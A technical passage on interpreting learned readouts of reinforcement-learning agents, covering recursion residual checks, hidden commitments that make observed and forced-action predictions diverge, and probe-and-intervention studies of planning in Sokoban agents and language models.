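Some readouts match neither simulation. The map for ten training sessions followed by rest is 0.55 from the one-session map and 0.35 from the always-training map. A readout with these distances might be based on a third continuation. It might also be poorly trained or reflect the stairs as they were during training, since Yau and colleagues found that what an agent has learned can differ from what a simulation shows.

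### Check which recursion the readout satisfies

If long simulations aren't possible, single steps may be enough. In the recursion for the state-action map, a row equals the next visit plus the discounted row for whatever the agent does after that. We can try different next actions in this formula and see which one makes the two sides agree. The residual is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sides.

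For the original one-step map, training at level 0 leads to level 1, where the row for resting is 10, 0, 0, 0 and the row for training is 9, 0, 1, 0. With resting as the next action, the formula gives 9, 1, 0, 0, which matches the map's row for training at level 0, so the residual is 0. With training as the next action, it gives 8.1, 1, 0.9, 0, so the residual is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. For the map for always training, the residual is 0 when the next action is training and above 0 when it is resting.

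| Row for training at level 0 | Residual if the agent rests next | Residual if it trains next |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0, 1, 0.9, 8.1 | 3.42 | 0 |

In an environment with random transitions, we have to average the differences over many visits before taking absolute values, because even an exact map has errors on individual steps. We also need to know which state the map counts first. If we apply this formula to a map that counts the present state, the one-step row has a residual of 2 even with the correct next action.

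A small residual doesn't guarantee an accurate map, because errors can build up over later steps. If the residual is at most r in every row, the total error in a row can reach r/(1 − γ), which is 10r here.

### When the agent has a hidden commitment

These tests assume that the state includes everything the agent responds to. Suppose an agent is always in the same recorded state and can choose c or l. In 10% of episodes it always picks c, and in the rest it always picks l. The recorded state doesn't show which kind of episode it is. We want a readout that predicts the discounted number of c choices if the first action is c, counting that first choice at weight 1.

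| How we get the prediction | Number of c choices |
|---|---|
| Average the observed episodes that start with c | 10 |
| Learn from updates that use the agent's actual next action | 10 |
| Learn from updates that average over the overall policy (10% c) | 1.9 |
| Force c once in an episode where the agent otherwise picks l | 1 |

In the observed episodes, a first c is always followed by nine more, so the total is 10. An update that averages over the overall policy uses a 10% chance of c at each later step, which gives 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Forcing the first c in episodes chosen at random gives the same average, since 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, but the total in any one of these episodes is 10 if the agent is committed to c and 1 if it is committed to l.

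The observed figure of 10 is therefore much too high for a forced choice in most episodes. An observed figure can also be too low. Suppose the agent starts 10% of episodes with a single c and then always picks l, and starts the others with a single l and then always picks c. The observed episodes that start with c give 1, but forcing c at the start of one of the other episodes gives 10. A readout fitted to observed actions can be too high or too low, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

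*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem using two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without being shown where the prize is, learns that opening a box always reveals the prize. If the model then picks a box itself, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the probability is 1/2. The error disappears if the model can see where the prize is. This meets the condition in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) that nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome.

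Forcing a fixed list of actions can give the wrong value for a policy that responds to events. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. If the agent has mostly hugged teddy bears and run from grizzlies, a model conditioned only on its actions predicts almost 1 for "visit the forest, then hug". Forcing a hug whichever bear appears gives an average of 0.25, while the best policy, looking at the bear first, gives 0.5. If staying at home gives 0.6, the agent should stay there, but a planner that uses the model will send it to the forest. A simulation of a sustained alternative therefore has to run the alternative policy, not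 a list of actions fixed in advance.

Rezende and colleagues solve the problem by giving the model a variable that the agent computes between its internal state and its action. For the agent that picks c or l, this variable could record which one it has committed to. But the agent never picks c when it is committed to l, so we would still have to force it to pick c to learn what follows.

We can sometimes detect a hidden commitment without knowing what it is. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, compare values averaged over whole episodes with values learned from one-step updates. They prove that the two always agree if the state description is complete, and almost always disagree in a broad class of environments where it isn't. Their theory concerns facts hidden in the environment, not inside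 the agent, so it doesn't strictly cover this example. The same comparison still gives 10 against 1.9 here, as long as the updates average over the policy and we look at each first action separately. If we average over first actions, both methods predict one c choice.

### Looking for plans inside trained agents

Researchers also use probes, small models that predict something from a network's internal activity. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. For each square, one probe predicts whether the agent will step onto it again and from which direction. Another predicts whether the agent will push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions form a map of the agent's plan. These predictions were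 far more accurate than predictions from the board alone.

Bush and colleagues trained the probes on the agent's own later moves in 3,000 episodes. Because the agent chose every action, including the first, "take this action and then carry on as usual" and "keep acting this way" describe the same future in these episodes. Accurate predictions there can't show which of the two the probe would predict after an unusual action.

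Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's plan from inside. They built levels with a short route and a long route. At every step, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also pushed the agent towards the long route until it took the first step. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the range of success rates across the network's three layers.

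| What takes the longer route | Trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is good evidence that the plan steers the agent's behaviour over a whole episode. Part of the intervention continues at every step, so it is closer to a change of policy than to a single forced move. But the plan for the long route belongs to the altered agent, so we don't learn whether the original agent had any expectation about that route. The levels were also easy. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) points out that most don't require long-term planning, and tests its own probes on harder ones.

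In another experiment, Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five steps, and the probes' predictions of its later moves improved during the wait. The probes therefore predicted what the agent would do once it could move, not that it would keep standing still. A stronger test would force the agent to take one step onto the long route without altering the network, read the plan, and compare it with two simulations, one in which the agent is free to turn back and one in which it has to continue.

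Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar Sokoban agent and found parts of its network, called path channels, that store its future moves. They altered these and other channels on 10,000 recorded steps and measured how often the agent's next action changed to the intended one. Altering the channels for box and agent movements worked 88.1% of the time, while altering channels that hold only the next action worked up to 99.7% of the time. A high score is therefore not evidence of a plan, and it doesn't show where the agent goes afterwards. Better evidence comes from erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps, which reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when done to the 37 others.

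The same problem arises in studies of language models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), probes could predict fairly well which animal some models would mention in the next sentence of a story, but altering the features the probes used suggested that those features had little influence on the choice. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model's information about the future may simply help with its current prediction.

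Even if an intervention changes an action, researchers still have to generate what happens next. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about games between language models, where one changed move alters the history that every later decision depends on. Its experiments therefore regenerate the rest of the game after an intervention.

### What to state alongside a readout

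Readers wouldn't need most of these tests if researchers stated four things:

- **First action:** which action the readout assumes, in which state, and whether the agent chose it or someone forced it.
- **Continuation:** which policy chooses the later actions, including any exploration, and whether it is the agent's current policy or an older one.
- **Horizon:** the discount factor or number of steps, and whether the count starts with the present state or the next one.
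- **Training data:** whose behaviour the data record, how often they include the action in question, and what the agent could respond to that the data leave out.

For the staircase, a suitable caption might be: "Someone makes the agent train once at level 0, and it then rests at every step. Visits count from the next state, with a discount factor of 0.9. The table was trained on the always-resting agent's own steps and 300 forced training sessions at each level." With the words "it then rests at every step", most people won't read the row as a forecast of regular training. For the agent that picks c or l, the caption would also have to specify whether the first c was observed or forced, because the same label could otherwise stand for 10 or 1.
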